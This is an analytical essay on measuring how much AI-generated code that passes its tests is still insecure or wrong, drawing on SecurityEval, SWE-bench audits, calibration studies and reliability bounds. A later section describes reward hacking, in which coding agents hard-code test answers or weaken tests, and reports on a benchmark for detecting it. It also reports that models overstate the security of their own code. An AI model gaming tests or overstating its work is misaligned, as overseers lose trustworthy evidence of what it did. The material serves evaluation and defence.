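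**Human review.** A person can ask what the program is for and who will be able to reach it. In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the security company Theori, explains that a reviewer has to know how many requests a service should handle to recognise that it is easy to overload. That number may not appear anywhere in the code.

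Human review is also the slowest option. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, a report on Theori's scanner, estimates that a human tester needs at least a day per application and the scanner about 40 minutes. Theori sells the scanner, so the comparison isn't neutral, but few teams could spend a day of expert time on every program a model writes.

### How far the detectors disagree

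Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, gave GitHub Copilot 130 Python prompts, each designed to elicit a particular weakness. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 24 of the completions (18%), and Bandit, a free analyser for Python, found it in 14 (11%). Checking by hand, the researchers found it in 96 (74%).

If the manual labels are correct, CodeQL's sensitivity was at most 24/96, or 25%, and Bandit's at most 15%. If anything, the prompts should have favoured CodeQL, because 36 of them came from examples in its documentation.

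Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found an even wider spread when they re-evaluated SafeCoder, PromSec and SVEN, three methods for making models write safer code. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix. They checked the output with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o as a judge, and unit tests that cover both function and security. The table gives percentages of all the programs each method was supposed to produce.

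| Method | Insecure: CodeQL | Insecure: Bandit | Insecure: GPT-4o | Insecure: unit tests | Non-functional: unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 13.1% | 18.2% | 72.2% | 27.6% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 8.7% | 18.8% | 63.3% | 33.4% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 1.5% | 19.3% | 79.2% | 26.7% | 60.0% |

SVEN's insecure share is 13.1% or 72.2%, depending on the detector. Much of that difference probably comes from broken code. The unit tests count non-functional programs separately, but the other detectors do not, and the study's definition of "insecure" can include code that fails functional checks. Under the unit tests, insecure and non-functional programs together make up 73.6% of SVEN's output, close to GPT-4o's insecure share of 72.2%. The similar totals don't prove that GPT-4o and the tests rejected the same programs, but they are a reason not to treat the whole difference as disagreement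 about security. Anyone comparing detectors on passing code should remove the broken programs first.

Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter "consensus" score, which counts a program as secure only if every analyser and the unit tests accept it. This score can't be higher than the share of programs that pass the unit tests, yet SafeCoder's consensus score is 10.2% and only 3.0% of its programs passed. The published consensus figures can't have been calculated by the stated rule, so the results for individual detectors are safer to use.

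Theori's researcher ran the Xint scanner on 28 applications that coding agents had built or rewritten, and it returned 8,827 raw detections. Removing duplicates left 513 distinct findings, as *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026) also roughly describes. Checking then eliminated 79 of these, so 434, or about 85%, remained. Counting every discarded detection as a false alarm would give a rate of 95%, but nearly all of them were duplicates.

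It isn't clear how strong that check was. One page of Xint's report states that proof-of-concept attacks proved the 434 findings exploitable, and Help Net Security repeated this. But the report's caveats call the findings "not exploit-proven" and describe a check against the source code. It is safer to rely on the weaker description. Precision ranged from 75% for the new applications to 94% for a large rewritten codebase. The report gives no sensitivity figure because nobody independently searched the applications for flaws the scanner had missed.

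### Patches that passed the tests and a model's review

Some coding agents divide the work among several roles, with one copy of the model reviewing what another has written. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined how flaws get through such systems. They gave seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, 150 Python tasks drawn from SecurityEval and from real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They obtained 1,030 usable traces, or records of what the agent did.

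A patch first had to parse and pass the available functional checks. The researchers then ran Bandit on the patches that passed and calculated a risk score, which rose when outside input appeared alongside a dangerous operation and fell when the code included safeguards. These two screens flagged 252 patches. Manual review confirmed 170 of them as security failures, including 39 with a relevant but incomplete defence. In one confirmed case, the agent was supposed to stop outside input from reaching a shell command. It added a length check and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place.

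The frameworks with several roles produced 115 of the 170 failures. Of those, 87 followed one of three patterns in which a reviewer role did not stop the flaw. For example, a planner omitted the requirement to keep file access inside a safe directory, an engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking that it was functionally complete.

This is good evidence that model review let serious flaws through, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because Bai and colleagues counted only the flaws that remained in the final patch, not the ones reviewers caught. The 17% figure (170/1,030) isn't a CVR either, because the denominator includes patches that failed the functional checks and the researchers chose later tasks partly to explore failure patterns they had already seen. They also didn't manually review the unflagged patches, so 170 is a minimum for this set.

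Manual review also had errors. A second researcher independently classified 35 cases, and the two reviewers disagreed on whether five of them contained a genuine flaw. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.63 for the full three-way classification. Human labels are often the best available reference, but errors in them can distort estimates of a detector's sensitivity.

### What a clean scan is worth

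In a set of 1,000 passing programs with a CVR of 0.40, 400 are vulnerable and 600 are clean. A scanner with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.80 flags 240 of the vulnerable programs and misses 160. It also flags 120 of the clean programs, leaving 480 unflagged. Of the 640 unflagged programs, 160 (25%) are vulnerable.

With π for the prior, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

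$$P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{unflagged}) = \frac{\pi(1-Se)}{\pi(1-Se)+(1-\pi)Sp} = \frac{0.40\times0.40}{0.40\times0.40+0.60\times0.80} = 0.25$$

If the scan flags a program, the probability that it is vulnerable rises to 240/360, or 67%. Unflagged programs are safer, but a quarter of them are still vulnerable.

Odds are easier to work with for repeated use. A clean result multiplies the odds of a vulnerability by (1 − Se)/Sp, which here is 0.40/0.80, or one half, so the odds fall from 2:3 to 1:3. If a scanner flags vulnerable and clean programs equally often, the multiplier is 1 and the scan doesn't change the estimate. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* describes roughly this situation for static analysers on working code.

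Even an excellent test can leave a lot of risk when nearly every program had the flaw to begin with. The log function starts with about a 90% chance of being vulnerable, or odds of 9 to 1, and a clean result from the same scanner lowers that only to 82%. Now suppose an exploit test catches 95% of forgeable log functions and never fails a sound one. Passing that test instead of the scan leaves odds of 0.45 to 1, or a 31% chance that the function is vulnerable.

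The same calculation can also give the sensitivity a detector needs to reach an acceptable risk. With a prior of 0.40 and specificity still at 0.80, a residual probability of 1% would require a sensitivity of 98.8%, far higher than that of any static analyser described above.

These error rates must be measured for the specific weakness being studied. If a scanner has no rule for log injection, its sensitivity to that flaw is zero, however well it does on average. The rates should also be measured on code that passes its tests, since an analyser may behave differently on half-finished or empty programs.

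### Correcting an observed rate

The same error rates can correct a headline such as "the scanner flagged 36% of our code". Flags come from vulnerable programs that the detector catches and from clean programs that it flags by mistake, so the observed rate f is

$$f = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for π gives the corrected rate:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{f+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Epidemiologists use this correction for imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example, it gives (0.36 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40, which is the rate the example started with.

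SecurityEval offers a rough check on real data, because Siddiq and Santos tested both Copilot and a second model, InCoder. If all of CodeQL's flags were correct, its sensitivity on Copilot's completions was 25%. CodeQL flagged 20 of InCoder's 130 completions (15%), so assuming the same sensitivity gives a corrected count of 20/0.25, or 80 (62%). Siddiq and Santos found 88 by hand (68%), so the corrected figure is a little low but much closer than the original 15%. The correction worked here because the prompts, target weaknesses and reviewers were the same for both models.

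Small errors in specificity can make the estimate badly wrong. With 36% of programs flagged and a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.70 gives a corrected rate of 20%, and a specificity of 0.90 gives 52%. The formula can return a negative number if the detector flags fewer programs than its assumed false-alarm rate would produce. This means that at least one of the inputs doesn't fit this code or that the sample is small. When Se + Sp is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero and no correction can make the estimate reliable.

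The precision of the result depends mostly on how many labelled programs went into the error rates. Suppose sensitivity comes from n₁ programs known to be vulnerable and specificity from n₀ known to be clean, and the detector then scans n new ones. The approximate standard error is

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}+\frac{\pi^2Se(1-Se)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0}}$$

With 50 labelled programs of each kind and 1,000 scanned ones, this is about 0.12. The corrected rate is 40%, plus or minus about 23 points, and scanning another 100,000 programs would barely narrow that range.

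A team with time for 100 manual reviews should usually review its own code. It could review 50 flagged and 50 unflagged programs, chosen at random. If 67% of the flagged programs and 25% of the unflagged ones are vulnerable, weighting each rate by its group's share of all programs gives an overall rate of 0.36 × 0.67 + 0.64 × 0.25, again 40%, with a margin of about 9 points. Reviewing 100 programs at random without the scanner gives a margin of about 10 points. A scanner this weak therefore barely improves the estimate, though it still helps a team decide which programs to fix first.

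People tend to skip reviewing the unflagged programs, but without those reviews nobody can estimate what the detector misses. The labelling procedure in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) is a reasonable model for the reviews. Two trained reviewers checked each sample for its target weakness, discussed their disagreements, and took any that remained to an expert.

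### When two detectors share a blind spot

If a second scanner has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, each clean result halves the odds of a vulnerability, and two clean results lower the probability from 40% to 14%.

But suppose 30% of the vulnerable programs have a flaw that neither scanner can recognise, such as an unusual way of writing to a log. To reach an average sensitivity of 0.60, each scanner must catch six-sevenths of the rest. The chance that both miss a vulnerable program is then

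$$0.30+0.70\times\left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^2\approx0.31$$

If the two scanners made mistakes independently, the probability that both miss a vulnerable program would be 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.16. But they share a blind spot, so if their false alarms are still independent, a program with two clean results has a 25% probability of being vulnerable, the same as after one scan. A third scanner with the same blind spot raises this to 28%, because its false alarms remove more secure programs from the accepted pile while the programs with flaws that no scanner recognises all stay in.

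In general, the probability that two detectors both miss a weakness is (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) plus the covariance of their misses, where Se₁ and Se₂ are the detectors' sensitivities. Estimating that covariance requires results from both detectors on programs known to be vulnerable. Their agreement on unlabelled code isn't enough, because detectors also agree when they both miss the same weakness.

Using one model in several roles makes shared mistakes more likely. In Bai and colleagues' study, 107 of the 170 confirmed failures came from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks had left the same weakness. On four of those tasks, six of the seven frameworks did so. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, but they also shared prompts and tasks, so the researchers rightly don't blame the model alone. These mistakes were made in writing code, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewing it, but a model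 that omits a safeguard when writing a patch may well fail to detect that it is missing when reviewing one.

*SecProbe*'s two judgments have this weakness too. They came from separate calls to the same model, and the expert saw only the cases where they disagreed, so an error that the model makes consistently would go unnoticed. A better second detector works differently from the first. An exploit test can catch a flaw that no static rule covers, and a static analyser can flag a part of the program that the exploit never reaches. The two may still miss the same flaw, but this is less likely than with two calls to one model.

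### Can a model score the security of its own code?

A model can state a probability that the code it has just written is secure, which would be a very cheap score if it were accurate. The relevant property is *calibration*. A score is calibrated if, among all the programs given a confidence of p, a share p really are secure:

$$P(\text{secure}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the programs into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the difference between the mean confidence and the actual success rate in each, weighted by the number of programs:

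$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b-\text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If a model gives every program a confidence of 0.90 and 60% are secure, its ECE is 0.30.

In February, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos tested how well three models judge the security of their own code, and they published the results in June 2026 as *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next 100 Python tasks covering 45 CWEs. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures (settings for how random the output is), or 36,000 programs in all. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate request, how likely the code was to be secure. A program counted as secure if it passed every functional test and withstood the exploit tests.

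| Model | ECE, all code | ECE, passing code | Confidence of at least 0.8 but not secure (share of all code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.29 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.25 | 0.15 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.41 | 0.29 | 38.3% |

The errors were overwhelmingly toward overconfidence. The first column is a little unfair to the models, because they were told to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but the scoring counted broken code as insecure. The second column excludes broken code, so it applies to a program that has already been tested. An average error of 15 to 29 points is still far too large to treat a stated confidence as a probability.

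Siddiq and colleagues call the last column False Trust, and it is easy to misread. At one point they themselves describe GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence code as insecure about 33% of the time, but that figure is a share of all its code. Only about 14% of its programs were secure. Even if every one of those received high confidence, at least 34/(34 + 14), or 71%, of the high-confidence programs would have failed. (Some failed because they were broken rather than exploitable.)

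A low ECE doesn't make a score useful either. If 14% of programs were secure, a model that gave every program a 14% chance of being secure would be perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer couldn't use its scores to decide which programs to inspect. The Brier score helps to expose this problem. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 14% would score 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.12. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence scored 0.38 over all its code, so always guessing the average would have been much more accurate.

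Other ways to obtain a confidence score did not solve the problem. The probabilities that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini assigned to the words of their code gave an ECE of about 0.80. Using the share of the 20 samples that passed the tests gave an ECE near zero, but that method needs the tests it is meant to replace and gives every program for a task the same score. When GPT-4o-mini listed possible vulnerabilities before answering, its ECE fell from 0.55 at the lowest temperature to below 0.10 at the two highest. Its Brier score at the highest temperature was 0.12, about what it would have got by always stating the average.

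Calibration got worse on larger tasks. When the researchers asked for patches to 125 real vulnerabilities in existing repositories, the average ECE rose to between 0.70 and 0.73. Part of the increase came from patches that didn't build, but the ECE was still about 0.5 among those that did. The paper's tables disagree somewhat on the ECE for the same settings, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the models did worse on repositories in every version of the figures.

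These are old or small models by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may be better at predicting their own mistakes. A team can test stated confidence like any other detector by counting "confidence below 0.8" as a flag, measuring the flag's sensitivity and specificity on passing code with known labels, and applying the same arithmetic. With enough labels, it can also replace each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level, so that 0.9 becomes 0.6 if 60% of the programs rated 0.9 were secure. Siddiq and colleagues recommend using confidence only to decide which programs a person should review first, and even that works only if programs with lower confidence are vulnerable more often.

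## Finding wrong behaviour that the tests missed

Some programs that pass their tests still fail on ordinary inputs. For example, the log function can fail when given an emoji. The share of passing programs with such mistakes depends on how often the model writes a correct program and how often an incorrect one passes the tests.

Call the share of right programs c and the share of wrong programs that pass β. If every right program passes, Bayes' rule gives

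$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{(1-c)\,\beta}{c+(1-c)\,\beta}$$

Suppose a model gets a task right 80% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Out of 1,000 programs, 800 right ones and 10 wrong ones pass, so 1.2% of the passing programs are wrong. If the model gets a harder task right only 2% of the time, and 5% of its wrong programs still pass, then 20 right programs and 49 wrong ones pass, so 71% of the passing programs are wrong.

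*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warned that tests can also reject correct programs. When they do, the share of passing programs that are wrong is higher than the formula gives, because fewer correct programs pass.

### Sampling until something passes

A developer whose program fails its tests usually asks for another, which raises the share of passing programs that are wrong. With one attempt at each of 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, 810 programs pass for the easy tasks and 69 for the hard ones. Of these 879 programs, 59 are wrong, or about 7%. The share rises to 25% with up to ten attempts per task. With unlimited attempts, every task ends with a passing program, and 36% of those programs are wrong, about 12 for the easy tasks and 710 for the hard ones.

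For any given task, a passing program is equally likely to be wrong however many attempts it took. For a hard task, that chance is 71%. Easy tasks are finished after an attempt or two, so later passes come almost entirely from hard tasks. In this example, a program that first passes on the fifth attempt has about a 70% chance of being wrong. A team that samples repeatedly should therefore record how many attempts each program took.

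In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, accepted those that passed the original tests, and graded them with a much larger suite. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model. This share was also higher for weaker models. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

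Stroebl and colleagues then applied a penalty for each wrong program accepted. When the penalty was four times the benefit of accepting a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. The example above gives similar results. Three attempts per task are best when the penalty equals the benefit, and one is best when the penalty is four times the benefit.

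These were 2024 models writing short functions. The share of wrong functions rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for the others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Stronger tests

The 5% slip-through rate was an assumption. To estimate the real rate, researchers have to find wrong programs that the original tests accepted. The most direct way to do this is to write better tests.

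*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a typical gap in the tests of Django, a web framework. The developers' tests check the output of `escape()` but never run `urlize()`, a downstream function that processes URLs. A patch that fixes `escape()` but leaves out a change that `urlize()` needs can therefore pass the tests.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. The method first finds the lines a patch can affect and adds tests for any that the existing tests don't run. The model then writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests that reject them.

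In one task, the developers' fix converts a database password to text before handing it to another program. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches from coding agents passed without the conversion. They failed when a new test used a numeric password.

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and the tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests were always right, that agent's patches were wrong on 37.8% of tasks, and the original tests had missed this on 16.6% of tasks. Its slip-through rate was therefore about 44% (16.6/37.8), far above the 5% in the example.

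Running more lines of code exposed wrong patches on only a few more tasks. GPT-5's first set of extra tests exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks, and covering the untested lines raised that to 198. Adding tests aimed at deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault changes.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where a new test required an incidental detail of the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. They call 53/500 a false-negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches rejected. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives a more cautious count of 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of all passing patches.

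The researchers also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. Forty-seven had faulty logic, and 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Only 14 had narrower mistakes such as a wrong type or a boundary error, so a reviewer who checks only for these would miss most of the problems.

### Differential testing with PatchDiff

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. It doesn't require knowing the correct output in advance, but someone has to judge any differences afterwards.

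Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used it on 877 passing patches that three tools had written for SWE-bench Verified. They first tried a simpler check, running every test file in each project, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. This check alone showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something.

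PatchDiff compares each generated patch with the developers' fix. It selects up to ten functions that existing tests call directly and that lead to the patched code. It then gives GPT-4o-mini both patches and the path from each function to the change, and prompts it to write tests that pass on one patch and fail on the other. To remove tests with erratic results, it keeps a test only if all 20 runs on one patch pass and at least one run on the other fails.

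PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Two general-purpose test generators found none in the 133 patches they were tried on, largely because they had trouble running on these projects. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of those 133.

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behaviour that differed. One of these 51 patches dealt with figures that a plotting library failed to save. It left the reloaded figure without its drawing canvas, while the developers' fix kept the canvas available.

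One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that, in one mode, sometimes raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch stopped the error by switching off the check in that mode, so the library then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. PatchDiff's test supplied an imaginary coordinate and showed that SymPy raised no error.

If 22 in 77 of the 260 differing patches are wrong, that makes about 74. Another 23 patches failed the developers' full tests without PatchDiff finding a difference. Together they come to 97 of 877, or 11%, give or take about 3 points because the sample is small. This is probably an underestimate, because it treats all the undecided patches as right and nobody inspected the patches in which PatchDiff found no difference. If the undecided patches were all wrong, the figure would be 31%.

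With 11% of passing patches wrong, the three tools' scores are about 6 percentage points too high on average, and roughly 13% of their wrong patches passed the benchmark's tests. The 13% is lower than the 44% from SWE-ABS partly because PatchDiff's figure counts only patches that a person judged wrong, and partly because the studies used different agents.

A developer asking for new code has no reference fix to compare it with. But half of the 22 wrong patches broke something unrelated to the issue. A developer can look for such mistakes by comparing the new version with the old one and questioning every change in behaviour that the request didn't require.

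### Comparing many samples

When there is no earlier version either, a team can ask the model for several programs and compare them with one another. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a measurement and supports it with a proof.

Let X be an input drawn from the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the program will meet in use. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be two programs that the model wrote independently for the same task, and f* a correct program. The incoherence I is the probability that the two programs disagree, and the error E is the probability that one program is wrong:

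$$I=P\big(\Pi_1(X)\neq\Pi_2(X)\big)\qquad E=P\big(\Pi_1(X)\neq f^*(X)\big)$$

If the two programs give different outputs, they can't both match f*, so at least one is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is then at most the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong. Both programs come from the same source, so each of those probabilities is E:

$$I\leq E+E=2E\qquad\text{and so}\qquad E\geq\frac{I}{2}$$

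The proof works for any source of independent programs, so a team can discard the samples that fail the tests and compare the rest to get a bound for passing code. The same reasoning covers whole programs. If 30% of pairs of passing programs differ on at least one input, at least 15% of passing programs are wrong on at least one input.

Suppose a model writes ten logging functions that all pass their tests, and the team then sends each a message containing a line break. Eight write the line break unchanged and two escape it. Two programs drawn at random from the ten, with replacement, disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. At least one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree, so the share of wrong programs on this input is at least half of 0.32, or 16%. Counting the groups raises this bound to 20%, because at most one group can be right. The true figure is 80%, because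 the majority is wrong, and a team that settled the disagreement by a vote would have kept the vulnerable version.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of 426 basic Python problems. They had each model write ten programs per task and compared the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. Among tasks where a model made some error, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. These figures count tasks, although the paper's abstract describes them as two-thirds of incorrect programs. A disagreement shows that at least one program for the task is wrong, but not which one.

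With two programs per task, GPT-4o revealed 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks and 33% of the faulty HumanEval tasks. With fifty, it revealed 81% and 82%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost, so it is worth trying before generating more samples.

If all the programs sampled for a task make the same mistake, they agree with each other and the incoherence is zero. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 5% and 11%.

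This problem is worse for some of the stronger models, whose samples are more alike. Disagreement between samples revealed only 30% of the faulty HumanEval tasks for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but 92% for the small model Llama 3 8B. Opus had an average error of 6.3% on HumanEval and an incoherence of 0.7%, so the bound guaranteed only that the error was at least about 0.3%. Models have improved a lot since then, and if their samples have also become more alike, the method will now detect less than the two-thirds average suggests.

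The log function shows how samples can agree on a mistake. If 90% of a model's versions write line breaks unchanged, ten independent samples have a 35% chance of all doing so, in which case the team sees perfect agreement. A long run without disagreement can put an upper limit on the incoherence, by the same arithmetic that bounds failures nobody has seen, but it puts no upper limit on the error. Samples from different models should help, though models can share mistakes too.

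Valentin and colleagues say that their method never gives a false alarm, but their proof assumes that each input has exactly one right output. When a request is vague, two programs can both satisfy it and still behave differently, as Wang and colleagues' 51 undecided patches suggest. In that case, the team should clarify the request before deciding whether the disagreement is an error.

### Expert review by project maintainers

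Settling many of these cases takes human review. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes). The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote the pull requests, which covered 95 issues.

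The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those, which shows how much their decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automated tests.

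The agents had one attempt and couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human developers normally can. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents can't write mergeable code. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use.

Maintainers may refuse to merge a patch that works correctly, for example because its code is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. The main reason they gave for each rejection was that the patch didn't solve the issue or had bugs, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor. Only the first two reasons indicate wrong behaviour.

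The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors. In METR's chart, the mix of reasons differs between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had more rejections for functional errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models in that area. A team repeating this exercise on its own code should count functional rejections separately and compare their rate with the rate for human patches.

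METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample is small and wasn't random, but it suggests that wrongly rejected patches are a minor problem on this benchmark.

The estimates for SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on who or what did the checking:

| Source | How it checked passing patches | Result |
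|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All of the developers' tests | 7.8% failed |
| Wang and colleagues | PatchDiff, then inspection of a sample | About 11% wrong |
| Yu and colleagues | Tests generated by GPT-5 | 19.8% rejected |
| *SWE-Proof* | Adversarial auditor | 26.8% overturned |
| METR | Project maintainers | Roughly half not merged, for any reason |

An older manual check of 251 patches from an agent running GPT-4, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 12.75% passed their tests but were wrong. It is therefore reasonable to start with an estimate of 10% to 25% for the chance that a coding agent's patch to an existing project is wrong despite passing its tests. The estimate should be higher if the project has sparse tests or the agent needed many attempts.

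These rates may be too low for new work. OpenAI warns in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems in training. A model that remembers the developers' fix is less likely to write a wrong one. OpenAI recommends the harder SWE-bench Pro instead, but its tests have similar gaps. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the Pro tests for 150 tasks, the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

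### Code that is written to satisfy the tests

The wrong programs discussed so far passed because the tests happened to miss their mistakes. An agent that can read or change the tests may also produce code that passes them without doing the job. For example, the code can check for the test inputs and return stored answers, or the agent can weaken the tests. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, because the agent earns the reward for success without achieving the goal.

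The slip-through rate for such a program is close to 100%, so passing the tests is almost no evidence that it works. Such programs don't explain the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues found, because the agents they studied couldn't see the tests used to evaluate their patches. The slip-through rate could be higher than in their study when the agent reads the tests as it works.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well models detect reward hacking. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them harmless. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions and three software engineers checked them. The sessions cover 54 types of reward hacking, including changes to tests, code written for particular test cases, and manipulated time limits.

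The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it could compare sessions in a group. These are macro F1 scores, although the paper calls them a "detection rate" and at one point describes them as the share of hacks found. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 for hacked sessions and the F1 for harmless ones. On a set split this evenly, random guessing would score about 50%.

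A detector can score below 50% and still raise reliable flags. One that never raised a false alarm but caught only a tenth of the hacked sessions would score about 43%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like this when judging single sessions, with perfect precision and very poor recall, so a session it left unflagged could easily contain a hack.

Models were best at recognising mechanical changes, such as edits to the tests, and worst when they had to understand the purpose of the work. They often accepted a hack because the user in the session had accepted it, or because the agent had openly described it. The sessions were artificial, so detection rates in real work may differ.

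Prevention is more dependable than detection here. A team can keep some tests where the agent can't read them and stop it from editing the rest. New inputs also help, because a program with stored answers will usually fail on them, or at least produce different outputs from a sample that solves the task properly. Code can raise a security score through similar shortcuts, which matters most when that score is used to train a later model. A team that uses a model to look for special-casing should show it several attempts at the same task together. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 34 points when it judged sessions in groups of ten.

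## Bounding the chance of failures not yet seen

When tests, comparisons and reviews stop turning up failures, some may still remain, and nobody can list them. A long enough run of tests without a failure does limit how often they can occur. The quantity it limits is the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that the program fails on one input from its real use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over all possible inputs x:

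$$\text{pfd}=\sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

P(x) is the share of real inputs that are x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. These shares make up the *operational profile*. For example, on a machine whose default encoding can't represent emoji, the log function fails on every message that contains one. If 2% of a shop's messages contain an emoji and nothing else causes failures, the function's pfd there is 0.02. If the same code runs at a company whose messages all come from temperature sensors and contain no emoji, its pfd is zero.

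### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile and the program handles all of them correctly. A program with pfd p had a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of doing this. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 tests the limit is 0.99%. That may not be good enough, since a service that receives 10,000 messages a day could still lose about 100 of them.

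The 95% describes the test, not the particular program that passed it. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that a classical confidence statement means that software with a pfd worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. If a model writes 100 versions of a function and each has a pfd of 1%, about five will pass all 300 tests by luck. A team that keeps regenerating until a version passes could easily end up with one of those five.

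Passing 300 hand-written unit tests doesn't support the 1% limit, because developers choose inputs that seem typical or tricky rather than sampling them in proportion to how often they occur. If none of the 300 inputs contains an emoji, the log function passes every test even though its pfd is 2%. If the tester instead draws 300 messages at random from the shop's archive, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one contains an emoji.

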